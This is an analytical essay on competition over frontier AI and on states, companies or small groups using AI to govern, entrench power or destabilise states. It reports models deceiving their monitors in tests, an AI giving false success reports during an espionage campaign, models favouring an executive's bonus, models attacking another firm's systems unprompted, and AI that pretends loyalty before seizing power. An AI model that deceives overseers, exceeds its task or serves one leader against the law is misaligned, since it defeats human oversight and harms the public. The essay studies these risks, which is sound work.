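# Competition over advanced AI when some actors may use it to govern or destabilise states

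## The actors, their aims and what a lead in AI means

Companies and states are competing to build and control AI that matches or exceeds top human experts in fields that matter for power, such as cyber operations, weapons design, planning and persuasion. If some competitors might use such AI to rule or undermine a state, the others have a reason to move sooner, which leaves them less time to learn whether their own systems are safe.

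The deployment problem is deciding when and how to use a powerful AI system when haste risks an accident and delay may let a less careful actor go first. Suppose a company has trained a system that can break into well-defended networks and that, in internal tests, sometimes deceives the people monitoring it. The company keeps the system in-house while its researchers work on the deception, but then learns that a rival, which tests less and releases faster, will have an equivalent in about four months. The company could release its system now, perhaps so that banks and power grids can find their weaknesses before the rival's customers do. It could keep waiting and accept that the rival's version may be released first. Or it could use the system privately to extend its lead, which would expose its own staff and computers to whatever is wrong with the system.

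Parts of this scenario already exist. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to stop releasing such models or even stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The sources are anonymous, so the report is better evidence that the debate exists than of how dangerous the models are. Still, the two companies are each other's closest competitors, and neither can settle the question from its own tests alone, because the right choice also depends on who the rival is, what it wants and how much difference a few months would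 make.

### Who the actors are

A few companies train the most capable current models, which the industry calls frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, with Meta close behind. A company can keep a model internal, offer it to vetted customers, sell it to everyone with safeguards, publish it, or combine several of these options. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and that paying subscribers get Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings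 as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and such a list would be as valuable to an attacker as to a defender.

Governments can regulate these companies, buy from them, or take control of their systems. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs list taking control of an AI system as one way an actor could gain a sudden advantage, and they include control gained through policy, force or coercion as well as hacking. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the developers of every frontier model since 2023 are under US jurisdiction, and Chinese models are some months behind. The hardware supply is also concentrated. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and note that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. A government with authority over such a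 supplier can slow rivals even if it trains no models itself.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Baidu did so with a new model in November 2026. Many of these developers are Chinese, and many have little computing power by frontier standards. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI also estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once others have copied it, even if they change their minds or a later law requires it. By contrast, a company that finds a flaw in a model it hosts can switch the model off.

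Finally, terrorist organisations, criminal gangs and disturbed individuals operate outside any law or agreement. None of them needs to train a model, because they could use a downloaded one, a stolen one, or a commercial one whose safeguards fail. An agreement among states and companies can therefore restrain them only indirectly, by limiting what the signatories allow to reach them.

### Governing a state and destabilising one

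Governing use means using AI to run a state's administration or coercive forces, or to take control of a state. It ranges from automating tax refunds to carrying out a coup, so we divide it into three kinds. In lawful automation, the officials who use the AI hold their power by law, and courts, legislatures or voters can still overrule or remove them. In entrenchment, officials who may have come to office lawfully use AI to make their removal impossible in practice. In a seizure of power, someone uses AI to take control without legal authority.

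The test for entrenchment draws partly on Stead and Hobbs, who treat power as an actor's ability to get what it wants even against resistance. They reserve "extreme" power concentration for cases that meet three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire great power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. A coup that collapses within a week would not qualify, because it seizes power without entrenching it. Nor would the many present-day regimes that disempower their people without AI.

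The lines hold up reasonably well in hypothetical borderline cases. A parliament might authorise its welfare ministry to let an AI system decide every benefit claim, and the ministry might then dismiss its caseworkers. This would be lawful automation, because claimants could still appeal to a court and a new government could cancel the programme. But after ten years there might be nobody left who could do the work by hand. Stead and Hobbs list this kind of technological dependency among the mechanisms of entrenchment, and here it could arise unintentionally. The case stays on the lawful side as long as the ministry keeps a working alternative.

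An elected president might, with parliament's consent, legally replace the riot police and intelligence analysts with AI systems that answer only to the president's office. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, as Stead and Hobbs point out, and any of these people could lead a challenge. A president who can do without them can lose an election and stay in office. By the test above, this is entrenchment even before the president refuses to leave, and whatever the president intends, because the means of removal are gone. It would not be entrenchment if the systems also obeyed court orders against the president, so whose commands an AI system follows is a constitutional question.

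It is harder to say where seizing power begins. Suppose a company runs a small state's tax collection and air traffic control under valid contracts, and announces that it will switch both off unless parliament drops a bill. The ministers stay in office and no troops are involved. Some of this is ordinary bargaining, since suppliers may end contracts and firms often threaten to leave over a tax. But when a supplier that the state cannot function without dictates legislation, it goes beyond bargaining and exercises a power that neither contract nor law gave it. Reasonable people could disagree about where bargaining becomes seizure. An AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately and relies on AI instead of human supporters, is a clearer case.

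Destabilising use means using AI to weaken a state's institutions, infrastructure or security, from outside or within. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives examples that include engineered pathogens, cyberwarfare and propaganda that erodes a shared sense of what is true. An opposition party that uses AI to forge thousands of voter registrations is destabilising the state because it is attacking the vote itself. If the party uses AI to write better leaflets, it is not destabilising the state, even if the government falls, because its target is the people in office and the vote still works. The same system can often be used both to govern and to destabilise. Software that finds security flaws, for example, can protect a ministry or shut it down, so an observer who knows only what a rival's model can do knows rather little about the rival's aims.

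### Malicious and reckless developers

A rogue developer is one that would deploy a dangerous system that others would hold back. It may be malicious, meaning that it wants the harm, or reckless, meaning that it gives the harm too little weight. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of each, although the malicious one involves a chemical weapon rather than AI. In March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, who wanted to bring about the end of the world, released a toxic liquid on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The reckless example is a hypothetical research team that openly publishes an AI system with biological skills to speed up medical progress, which also makes the system available to anyone who wants to build a weapon.

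The cult wanted deaths, so a warning about the danger would only have confirmed that its weapon worked. Malicious actors can be countered by denial, which means restricting access to the most dangerous models, guarding weights against theft, and strengthening defences such as disease surveillance. The research team, by contrast, wants roughly what its critics want but has misjudged the risk. Evidence may change its mind. Its behaviour may also change if legal liability makes it pay for harm it would otherwise ignore, or if a rule binds its competitors too, so that they can't publish first because it was careful.

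A dangerous release can become more likely as more groups gain the ability to make one, even if none of them is unusually reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that where many groups could each release something dangerous, the least risk-averse group may decide for everyone. If each of five groups has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a release to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty such groups it is about 64%, although each group is as careful as before. Real groups read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors are not independent and the true figures could be lower, but more groups still means more chances for one to get it wrong.

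The two diagnoses conflict most over openness. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes him acknowledging that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He judged that the benefit to shared safety standards outweighed this disadvantage. Sharing such information is sensible when a rival might slow down if others did, but it would simply help a malicious one.

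A careful developer that mistakes a reckless rival for a malicious one will withhold safety research that the rival might have used, and may convince the rival that it has to race. If it mistakes a malicious rival for a merely reckless one, it gives the rival knowledge and time. The two can look much alike from outside, since both hurry and both may refuse inspection. A careful company may also become less careful. Mills reports that at companies that profess caution, employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models fear that executives will choose profits over safety. Hendrycks and colleagues would attribute much of this to competition, which can push developers into unsafe deployments that are in nobody's interest.

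### What a lead is, and when it becomes decisive

A lead is the time, in months, by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability. It is hard to measure because capability rises in jumps as companies release new models. For example, a follower's model might score 150 on some index in June, after the leader released models scoring 148 in January and 153 in March. The lead is five months counting from the leader's weaker model and three counting from the stronger. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 150 in late January, which gives a lead of a little over four months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 sets out these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers smooth fitted lines.

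Unreleased models make it harder to tell who is ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, reads from OpenAI's chart a log-perplexity of about 0.76 for its best public model and about 0.73 for an internal one, where lower is better. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. A rival cannot directly compare its own figure with these. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average per piece. If a passage carries a total prediction error of 900 units, a model that splits it into 1,000 pieces scores 0.90 and one that splits it into 1,200 scores 0.75, even though both predict the passage equally well. So the company in the opening case might well believe it is four months ahead and be wrong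 by more than four months.

As of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI lead, with Google close behind, though the order depends on the measure. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Parekh finds the two companies tied on Epoch AI's index. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on the work tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first in user votes in *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology site.

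A leading model can still be weak at some tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. The Firefox result suggests that models are much stronger in some fields that matter for power than in routine work.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. This depends on what the lead lets its holder do, so the definition sets no minimum number of months. A year's lead in chatbots might bring only market share, while a few weeks' lead in a technology that disables an opponent's nuclear deterrent could be decisive.

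A short lead in AI could become decisive mainly because AI may take over the work of improving AI. The pace of progress now depends largely on human researchers. Once AI systems do most of the research, it will depend on how good those systems are, and each improvement will speed up the next. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart. If capability, on some scale of useful output, doubles every twelve months, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If automated research shortens the doubling time to three months, the same three-month gap makes the leader twice as capable, and with a doubling time of one month, eight times. The gap in months may also widen, because the leader reaches the faster pace first. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help drive fundamental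 advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

Faster research may not produce a lasting lead. Research also needs chips and electricity, which better software cannot quickly supply. Rivals can catch up by copying, too. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and replicate it. Automated research would break that cycle only if the leader advanced faster than its rivals could copy it, and progress so far cannot show whether that would happen.

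*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect advanced AI to lead to. Under the dominance doctrine, AI progresses rapidly, and the first actor to build a sufficiently advanced system keeps control of it and gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, progress is also rapid, but humans lose control of the system and no one wins. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over a great deal of human work but doesn't produce any technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. These doctrines have very different implications for a company that is withholding a system to finish testing it while a rival develops its own. If the dominance doctrine is right, a rival's head start of a few months could be irreversible, so waiting is dangerous. If the extinction doctrine is right,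 releasing first gains nothing, and the company should try to stop both projects. If the replacement doctrine is right, the company would mainly lose customers by waiting, so it can finish its tests. Much of the disagreement is about how much automated research would speed up progress and whether the people who build such a system could control it, neither of which anyone has yet observed.

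## Who might want to use AI to govern or destabilise states

Anyone who hoped to rule a state with AI would have good reason to hide it, so evidence of motive has to come from several kinds of sources. Documented acts are the strongest evidence, though one act can have several motives. Officials also state their purposes when they announce plans, but those statements are meant for an audience. Private statements that come out later, for instance in a lawsuit, tend to be franker, but few exist. The weakest evidence is inference from incentives, such as reasoning that an autocrat probably wants obedient machines because he would gain from them. This may well be right about autocrats in general, but it applies equally to all of them, so it doesn't help us distinguish a cautious ruler from a dangerous one.

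### The autocrat's staffing problem

An autocrat depends on subordinates, but the most capable ones are also the most dangerous to him, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to lead a coup. Many autocrats have therefore promoted loyal but mediocre officials, and their states have been badly governed and handled crises poorly. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) argues that AI offers two ways out. A ruler can use AI to watch subordinates more closely, which makes capable officials less dangerous, or can replace officials with machines that have no family, faction or ambition.

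Suppose a ruler is choosing between two candidates for interior minister. One would run the police well but has a one in ten chance of successfully plotting against him, and the other is less able but safe. If monitoring software cut the first candidate's chance of success to one in a hundred, the ruler might well appoint him. He might appoint neither if software could run the police itself.

China tried using AI to monitor public servants years before today's models existed. Chen's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* describes Zero Trust, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies developed. It compared records from more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as a sudden rise in savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. If the estimated chance of corruption passed a set level,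 it alerted the authorities. By 2019 it had caught 8,721 officials, although it ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. Most of those officials kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

Several local governments then switched it off. The project's researchers had started in poor and remote places to avoid provoking powerful officials, and they came to see little hope of extending it nationwide. Much of this account comes from researchers Chen does not name, and the local authorities did not respond to requests for comment. Still, it points to a difficulty any ruler would face, because the officials under surveillance also held the data the system needed. One party official in Jiangxi province said none of them had been willing to hand it over without pressure.

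Beijing's interest in monitoring officials continued after the system ended. In 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission and seven other agencies issued guidelines for AI that flags suspicious bids in public tenders and supervises the committees that review them, according to StratNews Global's *Xi Pushes AI to Root Out Bidding Corruption*. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes a case in Zhejiang province, where investigators detained a state-asset administrator after AI flagged several of his projects. They found that he had taken bribes from bidders to pay off committee members. The story comes from state television, which has an interest in showing that the technology works. These cases are good evidence that China's leaders want to monitor their officials, but weaker evidence that they want to detect disloyalty, since almost any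 government would like to catch officials who take bribes. The same databases could, however, be used for both purposes.

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, has announced the boldest plan to automate government work. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that within two years AI agents would run half of the government's sectors, services and operations. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions without a person directing each step. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* lists the aims as lower costs, higher productivity and faster services, and adds that the government will assess ministers on how quickly they adopt the technology. A month later the cabinet chose the first services to convert and approved a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media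 Office. On its stated terms, this is lawful automation. The announcement doesn't mention loyalty, and the government is not obviously preparing to replace the staff it is retraining, so the autocratic motive is inferred from the kind of state the UAE is.

Statements from Russia are blunter but commit the government to less. Maksut Shadaev, the digital development minister, told a Moscow forum in April 2025 that AI could "definitely" replace half of all officials, according to www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence can reduce the number of officials in Russia* (2025). RT's *AI can replace half of Russia’s civil servants* notes that he excluded doctors and teachers. Shadaev was estimating what the technology can do, not announcing a programme of dismissals.

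Margarita Simonyan, who heads the state broadcaster RT, said in an interview reported by Meduza (2024) that many of RT's presenters are already artificial and cost much less than real people. She added that they need no salary or insurance and that nobody can arrest them. Gunitsky and Schneier discuss her remarks alongside the case of Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor who walked onto a live Russian news programme in March 2022 with an anti-war sign. A generated presenter would never do that, which plausibly appeals to the Kremlin, but Simonyan's own reasons were mostly about money and convenience.

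Elected governments are automating too. Sanders and Schneier report that the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026, 70% more than in the Biden administration's last list. Albania appointed a virtual minister for public procurement in 2025. The Times of Central Asia reports that when journalists asked whether Kazakhstan would follow, an official replied that politicians are responsible for their decisions, and that the country might discuss handing over some powers once AI was right 95–97% of the time. Kazakhstan is not a model democracy, so the type of regime doesn't reliably predict who wants to automate, and announcing automation is poor evidence that a government wants to entrench anyone in power.

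Current models may already put a superior's interests before the institution's, a trait that an autocrat might value in a subordinate. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models in a business setting over 5,757 trials. Models that reported to the chief executive cut long-term investment to raise short-term earnings when the executive's bonus was at stake, although nobody had told them to favour the executive. An irrelevant detail added as a placebo had no effect. An explicit instruction to disregard the bonus reduced the bias more than general reminders about other stakeholders did. A company is not a state, but a similar bias in government could also work against the autocrat, because a system that reports to the interior minister could favour the minister.

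### Why the machines may not solve it

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that an autocrat can escape his dependence on people in this way. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. He has replaced a large group of unreliable officials with a smaller group that he understands less well. The engineers decide which threats the software flags and how it presents them. During a revolt they could delay an alert by a few hours, perhaps after a deal with the challenger, and nobody in the palace would notice. Gunitsky and Schneier call them digital praetorians, after the Roman imperial guard, which protected emperors and sometimes deposed them.

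The Kremlin's treatment of its programmers fits this account. When IT specialists began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. These measures suggest that the Kremlin needs its programmers, but they aren't evidence that it fears them, because any wartime government short of programmers might have done the same.

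Most autocracies can't build frontier models and would have to rent them from foreign companies. A foreign supplier has the advantage of not belonging to a faction within the regime, but it is subject to another government's orders. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable model, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it. Schneier recounts that the company could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. If a ruler had moved half of his ministries onto that model, they would have been unable to work.

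The system itself could also become the untrustworthy subordinate. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) draws a parallel with Zhao Gao, a powerful official at the Qin court in ancient China, who presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and then prosecuted the officials who said it was a deer. After that nobody would contradict him, and the emperor had no independent way to learn the truth. The paper argues that developers train many AI systems to win human evaluators' approval, and that such a system could come to control what a ruler sees while the ruler stays confident. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) adds that authoritarian states rely on loyalty and sacrifice, which software can only simulate, and that automation would leave them with more redundant and disaffected citizens.

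Other critics look at what happens after the software identifies an enemy. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that enforcement still depends on the people who make the arrests, and they can shirk or defect. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that every predictive system needs a threshold for acting, and that wherever the ruler sets it, he either punishes innocent people or overlooks real threats. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of ten million are plotting against the government, and that a system detects 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 990 plotters and almost 100,000 innocent people. The police could detain everyone flagged and turn their families against the regime, or demand stronger evidence and let some plotters go.

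These objections concern how well AI would serve an autocrat, and they weaken his motive for using it only if he believes them. A ruler who fears his generals this year may gladly depend on engineers, even if that dependence will cause him trouble in ten years.

### What governments have done with surveillance and policing systems

Governments' use of AI is best documented in surveillance and policing. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems from six countries. They traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its present state, using procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots, investigative reports and similar material. At each stage they looked for features that support six authoritarian practices: concentrating the means of force, weakening oversight, keeping safeguards only on paper, controlling information,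 repressing people before they act, and excluding particular groups. They expected these features to differ significantly between democracies and autocracies.

| System | Where | Stated purpose | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence-plate cameras | United States | Public safety | Police must log a reason for each search, but often enter vague ones |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion, with recommendations in place of regulation |
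| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city scrapped it |
| Lavender | Israel and Gaza | Identifying militants | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Security | It pools medical, location and phone data on Uyghurs, and simple rules then determine detentions |
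| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests |

Sania and colleagues found the enabling features in both kinds of regime, in different combinations. The common features included merging many databases, giving administrative records to the police, gaps in regulation, and staff who ignored the safeguards, none of which required a very capable model. Centralised systems such as the one in Xinjiang escaped oversight because the executive controlled them, while Flock Safety's network escaped it because responsibility was spread among a private company, its customers and the police.

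The study can't show that democracies and autocracies use AI equally badly, because it included only systems that already fell into worrying categories and left features that might prevent abuse for later work. Those features matter a good deal. Amsterdam audited its system, found the bias and abandoned it, while nothing comparable happened in Xinjiang. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) notes that control of information and pre-emptive repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that existed mainly on paper were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones.

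The study shows that a system's stated purpose can be a poor guide to its later use. Moscow introduced Sfera to make paying for the metro easier. Police later used it to find people who had joined earlier protests and arrest them before public holidays, when no protest was under way. Whether officials planned this from the start or noticed the opportunity once the cameras were running, the outcome for the protesters was the same. The Emirati government's stated aims for its agents may likewise be sincere and still tell us little about how a later ruler will use the agents.

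### What company founders said in private

Arguments about companies usually rest on what their position would let them do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that AI agents could give a handful of firms "unprecedented leverage over the state". Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers leaders within AI projects the people most likely to build AI systems with secret loyalties, which could be used in a coup. There is much less direct evidence of what such leaders want, or of what they suspect each other of wanting.

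The court record in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015, includes an email from September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. Ilya Sutskever sent it to Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship. For that reason, Sutskever wrote, it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. The email also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals.

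OpenAI's founders feared that a rival might use AI to rule, and within two years of starting work together they feared the same of one another. They said so in private emails, when OpenAI had no powerful product and little reason to exaggerate its importance to outsiders. The emails are therefore better evidence than a public warning would be that people at the top of the industry took the possibility seriously.

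The emails do not prove that Hassabis, Musk or Altman wanted to rule anything. Sutskever acknowledged that Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI. He objected to a structure that would have let Musk do so, and a person can object to such a structure without thinking badly of whoever would head it. The founders were also bargaining over shares and titles, and saying "you would have absolute power" is a useful way to resist someone who wants more of both. The emails became public through litigation, in which each side produces what helps its case, and they record what a few people thought in 2017.

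### Operations against other states

Some destabilising uses of AI have been documented. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it labelled GTG-1002 had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Claude's output also included false reports of success. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not easily check who was responsible.

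The GTG-1002 campaign shows that a state-backed group was willing to let AI carry out most of an intrusion, but it is less clear that the group wanted to destabilise anyone. Governments spy on allies as well as enemies, often just to learn their plans, and a spy generally prefers the target to keep working normally. But access gained for spying can later be used for sabotage. An article in Foreign Affairs warns that AI agents could soon lie dormant in critical sectors and then delete enough data to halt large parts of an economy. That is a forecast, and the campaign is at most evidence that AI can gain the initial access.

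Influence campaigns sometimes give clearer evidence of motive. In June 2025 OpenAI described accounts, probably of Chinese origin, that had used its models to write posts for both sides of divisive arguments in American politics. Because they wrote for both sides, their aim was more likely to deepen division than to help one party win. However, in May 2024 OpenAI reported that none of five covert campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel, had meaningfully increased its audience by using the company's services.

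Such reports are biased because American companies publish most of them, about accounts they have found on their own services. These companies are more likely to expose a Chinese or Russian operation than one by their own government, and they do not see operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers. The reports are therefore good evidence that certain states use AI in this way, but a state's absence from them is poor evidence that it does not. Attribution has also become harder. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems during a test, although nobody had told them to, so an attack by AI no longer proves that any person wanted it.

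### Groups without a state

Some non-state groups have openly said they want to bring down governments. Aum Shinrikyo went further and wanted the end of the world, and the Islamic State aims to replace existing states with its own. There is little evidence of such groups using AI for anything on that scale. Supporters of the Islamic State have used it at a much smaller scale, to generate newsreaders for propaganda videos.

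Criminals have used AI more seriously, but for different ends. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including emergency services and government bodies, and had threatened to publish it unless they paid. An attack on emergency services can weaken a state, but an extortionist has some reason to stop short of wrecking his victims, because he needs them to be able to pay. An extremist group with a skilled criminal's methods would be dangerous, but no well-documented case has come to light. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a group would hide its plans and would need to succeed only once.

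### Better us than them

Many people who want powerful AI say they want it because someone worse might get it first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued this at length in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that China has "hands down the clearest path" to a totalitarian state built on AI (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*), and pointed to its surveillance of the Uyghurs. He concluded that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

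Amodei considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own population entirely illegitimate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He also worries about autonomous weapons that would let a handful of people run an army without anyone else's cooperation. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, similarly argues in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that the United States should stay ahead of China while keeping the technology from concentrating too much power in corporations or the state.

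Abroad, however, Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The head of a leading AI company is openly recommending that democracies destabilise other states in order to protect democracy. Whether or not he is right, an actor can want to destabilise a state without wanting to rule it or bearing malice toward its people. An official in Beijing who read the essay would have good grounds to expect such operations and to want the means to resist them or reply in kind.

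Critics suspect that the defensive argument hides other motives. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win regulations that would hurt its open-model competitors, and that the company had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic's fear of rivals may still be sincere, but the contract is a reason to check Amodei's claims against other evidence. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes the surveillance in Xinjiang in similar terms to his, though it is sceptical that AI simply favours autocrats.

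It is less clear that defence alone can explain why a state would use AI to govern. A state that builds AI to keep a rival from dominating it need not want to rule the rival or tighten its hold on its own citizens. But it may find that it can't feel safe while the rival keeps developing AI, and may then want a say over the rival's laboratories and power stations, which is already a kind of rule. It may also come to want more control at home if it decides that critics of its AI programme are helping the enemy. In both cases the state ends up wanting control that it did not want at first, even though it could honestly describe each step as protection.

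One way to distinguish a defender from a would-be ruler is to look at which deals each would accept. An actor that only fears a rival's control should accept a deal in which neither side has the dangerous system, or both share control of it, as long as each can verify that the other is complying. A would-be ruler would refuse even then. But if there is no reliable way to verify compliance, an honest defender would refuse too, so the rival could not tell from a refusal which kind of actor it faces.

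## Whether a small group or a company could succeed

Seizing power over a state has so far mostly required many people to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper from April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this need. Its premises are that AI can do those people's work, that whoever controls the AI can make it loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, and that a few people may have sole access to the strongest systems. The paper makes no claim about how many people would attempt a coup, but it describes the most plausible culprit as someone who starts out wanting only a little more power.

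### Whether AI can replace the people a ruler needs

Dean Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI. In *These Parchment Barriers*, which he wrote in a personal capacity, he argues that political power depends on labour. Soldiers and police enforce a ruler's decisions, officials administer them, and workers pay for them through taxes. Any of these people can refuse. In October 1973, for example, the US attorney general resigned rather than obey the president's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Nixon. A more junior official carried out the order, but the outcry was so great that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

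The premise is more accurate if it says that many people have to go along with a seizure of power, even if only a few take part. Forethought itself mentions that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These small groups succeeded because everyone else stood aside, and afterwards they still needed officials and soldiers to work for them. In mature democracies soldiers expect one another to stay loyal, so coups there are rare.

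Research on dictatorships and weakening democracies since the Cold War supports this version. Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* puts the chance of stopping a slide into autocracy at about 7.5% when opponents rely only on courts, legislatures and elections, and at around 53% when they also have a broad civil resistance movement. Some of the difference may be because such movements form more easily where the government is already weak, but a strike can still work only if the ruler needs the strikers.

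Forethought offers a calculation to support the premise that AI can do these people's work. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for 10²³ operations per second, and estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion digital workers. A digital worker that thought ten times as fast as a person and worked 24 hours a day instead of eight would do thirty days' thinking in one. The range is enormous because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and the result depends mostly on the assumption about efficiency.

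Software can't arrest anyone, and Hong found that current models still fall short of an employee's standard even in office work. Forethought accepts that robots able to replace soldiers would take significant technical progress. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced. Its better argument is that a plotter needn't automate a whole army. If ten soldiers can take a capital while the others hesitate, a few units of robots might do the same. Even so, the premise that robots could replace soldiers has the least support from present evidence.

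Gunitsky and Schneier's objection that an autocrat who automates becomes dependent on his engineers also applies here. Forethought would answer that AI able to do AI research can replace the engineers too. Replacing them removes the last people who could betray the ruler, but it also leaves him with nobody who could tell him whether the machines obey him. Forethought accepts that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and that the coup could succeed until the systems took power for themselves.

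### Open and secret loyalty

An AI workforce is openly loyal to a leader if its developers have trained it to put that leader's orders above everyone else's. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The two usually agree, but if the head of state orders the robots to close parliament, what they do depends on how their training generalises to a case it didn't cover.

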